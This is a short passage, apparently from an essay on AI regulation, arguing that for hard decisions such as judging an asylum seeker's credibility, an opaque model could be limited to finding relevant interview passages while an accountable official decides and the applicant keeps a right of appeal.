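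The difficult cases are serious decisions with no agreed list of facts, such as judging whether an asylum seeker's account is credible. No scorecard would do this well, so Rudin's main rule would not forbid an opaque model. But a model can easily produce a fluent reason that is hard to check, and traces of its internal workings are not yet reliable enough to stake someone's safety on. A regulator could limit the model to finding relevant passages in the interview and leave the judgement to an official who must give reasons. The official's judgement would be untraceable too, but the applicant could appeal to someone who would hear the account again.
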